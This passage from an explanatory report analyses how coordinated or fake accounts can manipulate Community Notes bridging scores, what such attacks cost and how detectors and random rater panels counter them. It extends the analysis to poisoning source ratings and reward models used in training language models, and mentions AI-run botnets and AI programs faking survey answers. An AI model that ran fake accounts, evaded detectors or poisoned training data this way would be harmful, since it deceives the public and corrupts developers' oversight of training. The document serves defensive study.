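
Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater's position on a line of viewpoints, with zero in the middle, is f_u, and the note's lean along the same line is f_n. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X uses i_n as the note's score and shows the note widely only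 if the score exceeds about 0.40.

The program places raters along a line according to who agreed with whom in the past, and nobody labels the line in advance. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that which end counts as positive is arbitrary. According to Selvam and colleagues, the line usually matches political orientation.

The program finds values that bring the predicted ratings close to the real ones. It also penalises large values, which statisticians call regularisation. Li and colleagues explain that the method attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, so a note needs wide appeal to earn a high i_n.

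### Why one camp's votes run out

In a small example without the penalties, four raters at −0.4 give a note a 1 and four at +0.4 give it a 0. If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, we can estimate the note's numbers by fitting the best straight line through these eight points. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at the centre, where a rater with no leaning would sit, is 0.5. Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 for both μ and the average rater's generosity, and subtracting both leaves an i_n of 0.16.

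The table shows what happens when more people approve of the note.

| Approvals added | Plain average | Height at the centre | Note's score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 4 at −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100 at −0.4 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 4 at the centre | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8 at the centre | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 4 at +0.4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

A hundred extra approvals from the camp that already likes the note raise the plain average almost to 1 but don't change the score, because the line already passes through 1 at that camp's end. Four approvals from the other camp raise the score above the threshold.

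With the real penalties, a flood of approvals from one side can raise the score somewhat, though not to the threshold in this example, and the attacker in the last row needs more votes. X also requires f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), so a strongly slanted note does not appear whatever its score. Without penalties, an attacker would need seven approvals at +0.4 to meet both this requirement and the score threshold.

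So the bridging score stops the simplest kind of brigade, in which one camp votes for its own material. But an attacker can use the score to work out which raters' approval matters most.

The rows for approvals at the centre show a different weakness. Regularisation pulls the position of anyone with few ratings towards zero. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability, because without it the estimates for occasional raters would be mostly noise, but with it an almost unknown rater looks neutral. In the example, eight such accounts have the same effect as four from the opposing camp.

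### Posing as the other camp

X infers a rater's viewpoint only from past votes, so it treats an account that has voted like one camp as a member of that camp. Someone who controls several accounts can give them different voting histories and then have them all approve the same note. The note's score rises as if people who usually disagree had agreed on it. Selvam and colleagues call this *synthetic consensus*.

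The attack works without a software flaw because any system that infers viewpoints from behaviour will misjudge people who fake that behaviour, and Community Notes lets contributors choose which notes they rate. In a simulation with real data, the researchers gave each of 100 fake accounts a history of 100 ratings. The accounts' inferred viewpoints ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters.

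The researchers then asked how many extra ratings it would take to raise a note's score above the threshold of 0.40. They used the public data from January 2025, which held 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and examined notes less than two weeks old because X fixes the status of older ones. For each note, a program repeatedly added whichever single rating raised the score most, recalculating each time, until the score passed the threshold. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

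| Notes that start with a score below | Fake raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05, X's limit for "Not Helpful" | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24, the lower half | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40, all notes below the threshold | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7 per cent figure in the paper's abstract assumes that the attacker can place accounts anywhere that real raters are found, including the extremes. The figure is 7.0 per cent within the range that the simulated accounts reached.

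In this study, "lower quality" means a low score from the same formula that the attacker is trying to beat, so neither figure is a share of false notes. A note can score 0.2 because few people outside one camp have rated it. The attack works best on notes that raters are undecided about, and nearly all the vulnerable notes in the lower half started between 0.13 and 0.24. So few votes could not rescue any note that raters had clearly rejected, so the bridging score did protect against that.

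The count could be too high, because adding the best vote at each step may not find the smallest possible set, and an attacker who also manipulated the accounts' apparent generosity would gain extra influence. It could also be too low, because the calculation assumes nobody else responds. Once X shows a note widely, more people rate it, and their votes may bring its score back down.

The study covers only the matrix factorisation at the core of the system, and the researchers did not manipulate any notes on the live site. X has further safeguards, including checks for raters who keep voting together and a comparison with ratings that X itself solicits, which it added because of this research. The lead author was once an intern at xAI, and four of the other authors work there. They had an interest in reporting that X had dealt with the problem, so that part of the paper warrants more caution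 than the part that exposes a weakness in their own product.

### A vote against that counts in favour

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" vote can raise a note's score. This results from fitting a straight line to raters who are all from the same camp, not from a coding error.

Suppose four people at −0.6 and four at −0.4 have rated a note, and half of each group approved. The best-fitting line is flat, at a height of 0.5. Now somebody at −1 votes "Not Helpful". The new point is low and far to the left, so it pulls the left end of the line down and the right end rises. At the centre, where nobody has voted, the line rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A "Helpful" vote from the same person would have tilted the line the other way and lowered its height at the centre to 0.15.

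The program in effect estimates what neutral people would think of a note by extending a straight line through partisans' ratings. If the most extreme partisans like the note less than moderate partisans do, the line predicts that neutral people will like it more than either group.

The effect appears only when the existing raters are tightly clustered and the new one is more extreme in the same direction. The penalties also weaken it, and can cancel it when a note has few ratings. X requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side before it shows a note, so the note in this example would stay hidden. The researchers call the property undesirable and say such cases are rare. It matters less as a means of manipulation than as a reason for caution about scores based on one camp's votes, because the result far from the raters depends heavily on the assumption that opinion changes in a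 straight line.

### What the attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

C = c_m + n_v·n_a·c_a + n_v·c_v

where c_m is the one-time cost of the software that predicts how a note will score, n_v is the number of votes needed, n_a is the number of accounts needed for each vote, c_a is the cost of an account and c_v is the labour of casting a vote. Any eligible account could rate any note, so n_a was 1. With free software and ten votes from ten accounts, this gives their estimate of $30.50.

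Almost all of that estimate is one month's charge for phone numbers. An account must exist for six months before it can rate notes, so an attacker who paid for ten numbers over that time, at $3 a month each, would spend $180. The estimate also leaves out the cost of giving each account a voting history. At five cents a vote, 100 earlier ratings from each of the ten accounts would add $50, for a total of about $230.

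However, an attacker can reuse the same accounts. Spread over 50 notes, the $230 comes to less than $5 a note, plus 50 cents for the votes. Reuse makes the group easier to spot because the same accounts keep appearing together, but the model leaves out the risk of being caught. It also assumes that a suspended account costs its owner only the money spent on it, which is reasonable when contributors appear under generated aliases.

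The model is most useful for comparing defences. Making each vote slower or more tedious would add cents to an attacker's cost. A defence that forces an attacker to hold more accounts for each vote that counts would add far more, without raising the cost for an honest rater with one account.

### Bringing a good note down

A camp needs help from the other side, real or fake, to promote a note, but it can suppress one alone. In the simplified model, a note scores 0.66 if four raters at −0.4 and four at +0.4 all approve of it. If five more people at +0.4 then vote "Not Helpful", the average at that end falls to 0.44, the height at the centre to 0.72 and the score to 0.38. Each of the five used a single account and voted as a member of their own camp.

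Requiring both sides to agree gives each side something close to a veto. This is deliberate, since a note that half the public rejects will not persuade that half. But a brigade can also use the veto to hide a correction, without its members pretending to be anyone else.

X makes it slightly harder to remove a note than to block it. In some cases, a note that reached 0.40 must fall below 0.39 before X stops showing it widely. Attackers can exploit another safeguard. Raters may attach tags to explain their votes, such as a complaint that a note's sources are unreliable, and if a note collects many negative tags, the score it needs rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that hostile raters who used the tags could succeed with fewer votes. Running their calculation in reverse, they found that a handful of votes would bring many displayed notes below the threshold, although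 this again tested only the core formula.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an attempt to vote down a community note. An account called Shadow of Ezra made a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine that no credible evidence supports. A note refuting it reached "Helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked the followers of its Telegram channel, which had more than 160,000 subscribers, to rate the note as not helpful. The note lost its status after about a day. The Tow Center, Columbia University's centre for digital journalism, found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

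The sequence fits a successful brigade but doesn't prove one. A note that X displays widely attracts more ratings anyway, and some notes lose their status because ordinary readers find fault with them. To tell a brigade from ordinary readers, a researcher would need to know which ratings came from the channel's subscribers.

### When one rater in eight is hostile

Truong and colleagues examined damage to the whole system rather than to one note. Because nobody knows the true quality of a real note, they invented 20,000 notes and assigned each a helpfulness and a lean. They also invented 10,750 raters, assigned each a generosity and a viewpoint, and generated about 1.84 million ratings. These matched the real ratings in their mix, roughly 60 per cent "Helpful" and 37 per cent "Not Helpful", and in how unevenly raters spread their votes. The researchers then ran X's published code on the invented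 ratings and compared its decisions with the values they had assigned.

In a smaller test where honest raters each rated every note, the code made few mistakes and failed to publish only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. When the raters were still honest but most rated few notes, as happens in practice, it failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent in the baseline and over 80 per cent when raters differed greatly in generosity. The system therefore leaves many helpful notes unpublished even before anyone attacks it.

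The researchers then made some raters hostile. Without coordinating, these raters voted honestly on poor notes but reversed their votes on any note good enough to publish. When about 12 per cent of raters behaved this way all the time, the system published only unhelpful notes.

In this simulation, hostile raters blocked good notes much more than they got bad ones published. The share of unhelpful notes that got through hardly changed. They made up all of the published notes in that last result because no good ones were left.

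A more selective group reversed its votes only on good notes that leaned one way. When it made up about 5 per cent of all raters, the targeted notes began to be suppressed more than the rest, and at about 20 per cent the system published none of the helpful ones. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20 per cent to 1 per cent, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. The group had to be larger than the indiscriminate one, probably because each member misrated only about half as many notes. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

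A few hostile votes per note are enough in both studies, although one reports percentages of raters and the other fewer than ten votes. On X, whose 2025 data included more than 1.15 million raters, 5 per cent would be about 58,000 people. But an average note in the simulation had only 92 ratings, so 5 per cent of raters cast about five of them and 20 per cent about 18. Truong and colleagues needed thousands of hostile raters for their largest attacks only because they attacked thousands of notes at once, whereas a group with one target can use all its votes on that note.

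The hostile raters in the simulation had two advantages that real ones would lack. They knew exactly how helpful each note was, so every vote served the attack, and the researchers chose them at random, so they came from both camps. Members of a partisan brigade would mostly come from one camp, and the formula would attribute part of their hostility to viewpoint. The 12 per cent figure also comes from one simulated dataset at each setting, whereas the researchers repeated the selective attack a hundred times.

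### Why the rater filter failed

X's rater filter drops anyone whose votes matched the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time. The code then recalculates the scores without their votes.

The filter removed most indiscriminate hostile raters when they were few, but it stopped working when they reached about 12 per cent. By then their votes were deciding outcomes, so hostile raters who had helped to reject a good note appeared to have judged it correctly, and honest raters who had approved of it appeared to be wrong.

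Even before the filter failed against the selective attackers, it did harm, because most of the raters it removed were honest. Turning it off made little difference to how many helpful notes went unpublished.

Goyal and colleagues propose weighting each rater instead of using a cut-off. They replace i_n in the formula with ρ_u·i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely the rater's votes follow the quality of notes after accounting for the rater's generosity and viewpoint. Every rater's weight starts near 1. It falls if they approve of everything or vote purely by camp, which reduces their influence over scores.

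The researchers also tested the obvious alternative on real data, giving more weight to the raters whose votes the formula predicts best. More politically extreme raters received more weight, because committed partisans are easier to predict than thoughtful people with mixed views.

In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the new formula needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the existing one to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Because no independent record of quality exists, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the notes' scores after many ratings had come in. When they added simulated coordinated attackers, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the existing formula.

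They present this as protection against naive attacks, not as a guarantee. As with the influence limiter and EigenTrust, an attacker could still build a good record and then misuse it, and synthetic consensus depends on accounts with plausible histories.

### What a single line of disagreement misses

All these formulas place people on one line, which on X mostly runs from political left to right. A group with members at both ends can therefore produce a high bridging score without disguising itself. Customers of a supplement company, fans of a singer or members of a religious movement may vote for different parties and still support the same cause. If twenty customers from both ends approve of a note that praises the company, the formula treats this as agreement across a divide, even though they disagree about politics and not about the company.

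The same gap lets through mistakes that both camps share. If people on the left and right both believe a false claim about a vitamin, a note supporting it can fully meet the requirement for agreement. The people who know better might be doctors, who do not form a separate camp on a political scale.

Adding more lines, such as one for politics and another for religion, could account for more kinds of division, but a program has to discover those lines from the ratings. Truong and colleagues note that bias can also follow race, gender, age or social class, and that their own simulation, which used one line because X does, was the easiest test they could set. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra lines may capture writing style, tone or a taste for jokes, so a note could earn credit for uniting people who like humour with people who don't.

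Goyal and colleagues also say that a typical rater scores fewer than 1 per cent of notes, which is so little data that estimates of a rater's position on additional lines would be partly noise. They argue that one line captures most political conflict, at least in the United States, where a single dimension accounts for more than 83 per cent of the variation in congressional votes. That is a good reason to use one line for notes about American politics, but a much weaker one for rating medical websites, or news outlets in a country where language or religion divides people more than party does.

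### If bridging scores rated news sources

A developer could use the same formula to rate sources, with websites in place of notes. In the two-camp example, the height of the line at the centre is the average of the two camps' mean ratings, however many people each camp contains. Pennycook and Rand gave news sites this same equal-weight score, ½(D + R). Their survey asked people which party they supported, whereas Community Notes infers their camp from how they rate notes.

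The comparison suggests that bridging would work well with honest raters. In that survey, requiring an average rating of at least 2 from each party would have separated mainstream outlets, as a group, from the hyperpartisan and fake news sites.

The more elaborate formula makes party membership harder to fake because it infers membership from ratings instead of asking for it. A fake Republican then needs a rating history that resembles a real one's, rather than a single click, and building that history takes time and leaves evidence. But most people know only a few news sites, so honest raters would have short histories too, and the formula's penalties would leave many of them near the centre. New fake accounts would then be hard to tell from casual readers, and approvals from the centre carry considerable weight.

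An attacker would also have more time, because a source rating stays open for years, while X fixes a note's status after two weeks.

The larger problem would be that either camp could veto a source. If a Community Note fails to win support from both camps, the post appears without it, but if a source fails, the developer removes its text from the training data. A party could tell its supporters to mark down every outlet that had criticised its leader. This could push those outlets below the required level of cross-camp agreement, even if every rating came from a real person who sincerely distrusted them. Sites that nobody had organised against would stay in. A developer could reduce the harm by giving disputed sources less weight instead of removing them.

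### If bridging scores became a reward

Reinforcement learning from community feedback would reward a model for text with a high predicted i_n. The attacks on notes do not transfer directly, because a reward model learns from many notes. Ten fake votes on one note out of 1.85 million would probably have no effect on it. An attacker would have to influence many notes on one subject to make the reward model learn a general preference.

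In another respect, training would make the attacker's task easier. In the simplified example, a single approval from the opposing camp raises a note's score from 0.16 to 0.26. That is still too low for X to show the note, so the attack fails there. A reward model learns from the ratings themselves and has no threshold, so the same attack would still shift the example it learns from. Safeguards that only hide notes would not help unless the developer also removed the suspicious ratings from the training data.

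Suppression would also carry over into training. If a group voted down every sound note that leaned one way, a reward model trained on the results would learn to predict low approval for such notes, and the writing model would learn to avoid them. Truong and colleagues warn that adding language models to Community Notes as writing aids could make the system more vulnerable to coordinated raters. They did not test this, and neither their study nor Selvam's included a reward model trained on manipulated notes.

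## Can suspicious voting be detected, or avoided by choosing raters at random?

Accounts that pose as opposing camps can earn a high bridging score, but they still have to vote for the same targets. An operator can search the voting records for that pattern. It can also choose the raters itself, so that an attacker's accounts rarely get to vote on the target.

### What detectors look for

Programs that detect coordinated accounts are based on the assumption that real people mostly act independently, so two strangers rarely do the same unusual things. The programs look for accounts that share the same links, use the same hashtags in the same order, post nearly identical text or repost something within seconds of one another. In a system for rating news sources, the equivalent would be accounts that rate the same little-known sites the same way at about the same time.

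*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of this kind on state-backed campaigns from six countries. Twitter had suspended the campaigns' accounts and released their 49 million tweets. The researchers compared these accounts with genuine users who had discussed the same topics in the same periods.

Their program records which accounts shared which items, such as links. It gives popular items less weight, because two people who both link to the BBC may have little else in common. It then scores the similarity of each pair of accounts from 0 to 1 and connects similar accounts in a network. Each account is scored by its *eigenvector centrality*, which is high for an account that resembles many high-scoring accounts. The program removes the low scorers and treats the rest as suspects. The researchers built a network for each of five kinds of behaviour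 and got better results by combining them.

The same arithmetic applies to ratings. Suppose that, among 1,000 accounts, 500 have rated each famous news site and ten have rated each local one. A common way to weight a site is to divide 1,000 by its number of raters and take the natural logarithm, which gives 0.7 for a famous site and 4.6 for a local one. If two accounts have each rated one famous site and one local site, their similarity is 0.02 when they share only the famous site and 0.98 when they share only the local one.

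The combined network had an AUC of 0.84, meaning the program ranked a campaign account above a genuine one 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Older methods, which cut the weaker links in a network, averaged between 0.47 and 0.61 with the settings earlier researchers had used. Luceri and colleagues also trained a model on accounts that Twitter had already labelled, and it reached 0.95. More than 95 per cent of the accounts flagged by its most cautious version belonged to campaigns.

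These figures may overstate how well the method works. The test included only campaigns that Twitter had already caught, so it left out any that hid better. The researchers also had about 5,000 tweets for the average campaign account and about 80 for the average genuine user. Accounts with more tweets have more chances to overlap with others, so the program may have partly detected activity rather than coordination. It would also have less to compare in ratings than in tweets, because ratings contain no text, links or hashtags.

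### How much agreement is too much?

A program that searches a network for a tightly connected group will find one even in random noise. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, instead asked how often independent accounts would appear as closely synchronised as the suspected ones.

For each item that two accounts both acted on, the program measures the average time between their actions. It then repeats the measurement 100 times with randomised timestamps and counts how often the average gap is at least as short as the real one. If that happens in three of the repeats, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The program then combines the p-values for all the items the pair shares.

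Whether votes look coordinated depends on what the random replays preserve. One version keeps each account's usual hours, so two people who both read the news at breakfast do not look coordinated. Another draws the times from everyone who acted on the item, so a rush of votes after a newspaper scandal doesn't count as evidence of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues found that this choice changed how detectable coordination appeared for most of the seven kinds of behaviour they studied.

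They also derived a limit on what any detector can do. For a fairly small group of *k* coordinated accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if the group's signal is weaker than

μ = √(2·ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

where μ measures how far the evidence of synchrony between the group's members exceeds what chance would produce. Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is about 0.3 for a group of 100 and 1.2 for a group of ten. The smaller group has to be about four times as conspicuous before anyone can reliably detect it. This is awkward for Community Notes, where fewer than ten votes can sometimes change a result. Combining several independent kinds of evidence helps: four equally informative kinds halve the limit. The formula is an approximation for large populations and assumes that each pair of accounts supplies independent evidence.

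The researchers then tried their method on 26 known influence operations. It matched the known answers better than earlier methods had, although the tests were not exactly equivalent. But the search programs also returned groups significantly denser than chance when they missed the real operation. A dense cluster of accounts is therefore not enough to show that the detector has found a campaign.

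*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) examined claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. Iannucci and colleagues reported that the statistical evidence for this coordination disappeared once they included ordinary accounts for comparison.

### What X does with correlated votes

Community Notes has a detector for raters whose votes match suspiciously often. X can drop their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see whether it changes sharply, according to Selvam and colleagues. In May 2025 X extended the detector to coordination between note writers and raters. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) quotes X as saying that the system automatically stops such ratings from helping a note reach "Helpful" status. X uses only public data for this, so outsiders can check its decisions, but attackers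 can also study them.

Another safeguard recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. In a system with 1.15 million raters, that would be about 1,150 people. If the new score is too low, the note must gather more ratings before X shows it widely.

Both measures make it riskier to reuse accounts. If the same ten accounts promote 50 notes, every pair of them votes together 50 times. If an attacker with 100 accounts used a random ten for each note, the average pair would vote together less than once. The group would be much harder to find, but its phone numbers, at $3 a month each, would cost $300 a month instead of $30. The detector can therefore make an attack more expensive even if it never catches one. Selvam and colleagues tested only the core scoring formula, so their experiments cannot show how many coordinated votes the safeguards catch.

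Outside analysts have found at least one apparent campaign. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that a group of X users worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove corrective notes from Conservative Party accounts. The number of visible notes appears to have fallen more than usual on 84 tweets by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other accounts tied to the party. Indicator could not establish who was behind the campaign. Finding such a group after an election doesn't help voters who missed the notes, but a developer could still remove the group's votes before training on them.

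### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

A detector with low error rates can still flag mostly honest people if fakes are rare. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1 per cent are fake. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest accounts. It flags 9,000 fakes and 19,800 honest accounts, so only about 31 per cent of the flagged accounts are fake.

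The general formula is

share of flagged accounts that are fake = πs / (πs + (1 − π)e)

where π is the share of all accounts that are fake, *s* is the share of fakes that the detector catches and *e* is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. The table keeps the detector the same and changes only the number of fakes.

| Fakes among 1,000,000 accounts | Fakes flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
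|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

If 1 per cent of accounts are fake, the detector would have to cut the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten flagged accounts to be fake.

The same problem affects published accuracy figures. About 6 per cent of the accounts in Luceri and colleagues' data belonged to campaigns. If 95 per cent of a detector's flags were correct on that data, then with the same error rates about 76 per cent would be correct on a site where 1 per cent of accounts were fake, and about 24 per cent where only 0.1 per cent were fake.

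How much this matters depends on what the operator does with flagged accounts. A ban would punish 19,800 innocent people in the main example. If the operator only left flagged votes out of the average, fakes would fall from 1 per cent of all accounts to 0.1 per cent of those still counted, but 2 per cent of the honest votes would be lost. That would be worthwhile if the detector's mistakes were random.

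### Communities that honestly agree

The people a detector wrongly flags are likely to have a lot in common. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and shared identities can make people act alike without planning to.

A detector could mistake honest voters for a fake network. For example, 80 nurses might all give a website a 0 in the same week because a medical newsletter they read reported that it sells a dangerous remedy. They might also have rated the same dozen specialist health sites, which few other people know. The detector gives extra weight to agreement about obscure sites, so the nurses would look even more suspicious. A developer who discarded their votes would lose some of the best-informed ratings of health sites.

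The damage to a single source can be large. If 20 satisfied customers have given the remedy site a 1, discarding the nurses' votes raises its average from 0.20 to 1. An attacker might try to provoke this mistake by opening fake accounts that copy the nurses' votes. The operator could reduce the harm by counting a close group as a few independent raters instead of none.

Some detectors ignore accounts with little activity, which spares many casual users from being flagged. The method in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) excludes accounts linked to fewer than five of the items it compares, such as particular hashtags or web addresses. But an attacker could use each account four times and then abandon it. The method is also cautious when matching copied images. At the setting its researchers chose, 98 per cent of the matches were correct, but it found only 64 per cent of the duplicates.

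### AI-run accounts that vary their behaviour

Fake accounts can vary the details that detectors compare. Recent studies have found coordinated accounts changing the intervals between their posts and imitating the language of genuine communities, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). Language models make this easier, because one program can give every account its own personality and style. It can also have the accounts talk to real users.

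*TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence operations on Telegram, cites documented cases of botnets that run on language models. It also cites BotSim, an experiment in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet of this kind. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* reports on research in which AI agents reproduced coordination patterns like those of real campaigns without direct human control.

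This is good evidence that a detector needs regular retraining, but weaker evidence that coordination has become undetectable. BotSim tested whether a program could recognise individual bots, and a coordinated group may still be detectable even when each member looks human. Detectors can also compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording. *TeleTwin* sets out to test, among other things, how much coordination this method detects after an AI has rephrased or translated the posts.

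Ratings contain no text, so an AI program that casts them has no writing style to disguise. It can spread its votes over several weeks and rate hundreds of unrelated sites believably, but its accounts must all eventually vote for the target. A detector can look for repeated overlap if the accounts share many targets, but if they share only one, their votes may look the same as those of people who happen to agree.

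A document published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, recommends the more drastic step of excluding any country with a history of coordinated disinformation networks from community notes. The notes rely on diverse, independent raters acting in good faith, and the document warns that AI will make it easier to create and run networks that violate these conditions. Excluding a country would prevent manipulation there but also deny honest residents any say.

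### Inviting raters instead of waiting for them

On an open site, an attacker can have every account rate the same target. If the operator chooses who rates each source, most of those accounts won't be asked to rate it. Epstein and colleagues argue that a coordinated group could then succeed only if the operator happened to invite many of its members. They add that the operator could exclude accounts with suspicious profiles from the draw.

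Random selection works against brigades of real people, which identity checks cannot stop. Suppose 81 members of a brigade belong to a pool of 100,000 raters, and the operator invites 200 people at random to rate a site. There is an 85 per cent chance that none of the 81 would be invited. A movement with 20,000 members in the pool would receive about 40 of the 200 invitations. Its influence would be proportional to its size, which is arguably how a fair survey should work.

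Inviting people can be inexpensive. For the 2020 experiment, Lucid charged $1 per participant, and each participant rated 30 sites. At that price, 200 ratings for each of the 24,118 domains in Science Feedback's data would cost about $161,000. A large AI developer could afford this, but many of the ratings would come from people who had never heard of the site they were rating.

Paying participants creates another risk. Lucid's suppliers reward people with cash or points, so someone could profit by having an AI program complete surveys under several names. Survey companies often include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch people who aren't reading the questions. A language model can follow such an instruction, so passing the check is poor evidence that a human answered. Someone who cheats for the money may not care how news sites are rated, but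 the survey would still record an AI model's opinions of them.

### How X compares invited raters with everyone else

X uses a partial form of invitation, which Selvam and colleagues call *population sample filtering*. Contributors rate some notes they come across while using the site, and others because X sends them a notification or lists the note in a "Needs Your Help" feed. X calculates a second score from only the ratings it solicited. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X does not give the note "Helpful" status. Everyone can still rate any note, so the system keeps the volunteers' votes.

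Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X invited 1 per cent of accounts to rate each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. Honest contributors would still need only one account each. The attacker would need 1,000 accounts to have ten invited on average, which would raise the cost of the ten-vote attack from $30.50 to about $3,000. Even then, the chance of getting at least ten invitations would be only slightly better than even. For a 95 per cent chance, the attacker would need nearly 1,600 accounts.

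The estimate assumes that the attacker still needs ten votes. Fewer might be enough if the invited group is small, because each vote then has more effect on the second score. The attacker could also reuse the 1,000 accounts. If it manipulated 50 notes in a month, the phone numbers would cost about $60 a note.

Random invitations would also leave less evidence for the detector of correlated votes. If X invited a random 1 per cent of raters to each note, it would invite any given pair of the attacker's accounts to the same note only once in 10,000 notes, on average. Their invited votes would therefore show almost no repeated overlap, though their other votes still might.

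The filter can stop X from showing a note that coordinated accounts have promoted, but it does not restore a good note that a brigade has voted down.

### How many fakes a random panel can tolerate

Random selection produces panels that have, on average, the same share of fake accounts as the pool they are drawn from. The next table gives the probability that fake accounts form a majority of a panel, assuming everyone invited accepts.

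| Fakes in the pool | Majority of a 15-person panel | Majority of a 101-person panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 0.4% | Practically zero |
| 30% | 5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |

A panel of 15 is very safe when a tenth of the pool is fake, but at 30 per cent the attacker would control one panel in 20. At that rate, if a developer used such panels to rate 24,000 websites, the attacker would decide the ratings of about 1,200. Larger panels greatly reduce this risk as long as fake accounts are a minority of the pool. But if anyone can open accounts in bulk, an attacker can keep adding them until they are the majority, so the operator still needs something like proof of personhood.

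Real people often ignore invitations, but an attacker's program can accept every one. If 10 per cent of the pool is fake, and all the fakes but only one in ten honest people respond, fakes make up about 53 per cent of respondents. The chance that they form a majority of a 15-person panel is then about 58 per cent, compared with 0.003 per cent if everyone responded. Enlarging the panel to 101 would raise the chance to about 70 per cent. An operator would have to track how many people respond as well as how many it invites.

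Attackers can also win without a majority. In a panel of 15 where the 13 honest members split seven to six, two fakes who join the smaller side decide the result. If a tenth of the pool is fake and everyone responds, 45 per cent of panels will contain at least two fakes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority of hostile raters could also suppress the notes they targeted. Random selection therefore gives the most protection on questions where honest raters largely agree, such as whether to exclude an obvious hoax site.

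### Checks before training and before release

A developer that trains on ratings from another website cannot choose the raters, but it can test the data. It could score each source with all the ratings, then again without the accounts that a detector flags, and again without the most active raters. If a source's score changes sharply, an employee can review the source and its votes before its pages enter the training data. The employee could also restore the votes of the nurses in the earlier example.

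X runs similar comparisons on notes, but it hasn't published a catch rate, so they show only that the checks are practical at that scale. A developer could measure its own catch rate by adding simulated fake accounts to a copy of the data and counting how many the detector finds. This would test only the attacks the developer had thought of, and a detector that performed well could still miss a more patient attacker.

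Some training methods give a mathematical guarantee that limits how far hostile data can move the result, without having to identify fakes, but they can lose accuracy. Bose and colleagues study methods that do this by adding random noise or pulling their estimates towards a fixed value. They choose the settings by balancing accuracy on honest data against the worst damage an attacker could do while watching the training and adapting to it. Such a guarantee covers only a stated share of hostile data, which a developer using public ratings would have to guess. Bose and colleagues have not worked one out for language models.

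After training, a general test of the model may miss the damage, as one did in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. Graf and colleagues detected small planted preferences with a more specific test, but they knew which companies to ask about because they had planted the text themselves.

A developer could use the data checks to decide what to test in a model. If removing suspicious accounts changed the scores of 30 news sites, the developer could train two versions of the model, one with those accounts' ratings and one without, and ask both about the 30 sites. Training a large model twice would be expensive, and testing small models instead might give misleading results, because in Graf's experiments the bias survived instruction tuning better in the smallest models. No published study appears to have tested whether this comparison catches manipulated source ratings. If it worked, the developer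 would learn how much the suspicious votes affected the model without having to prove who had cast them.
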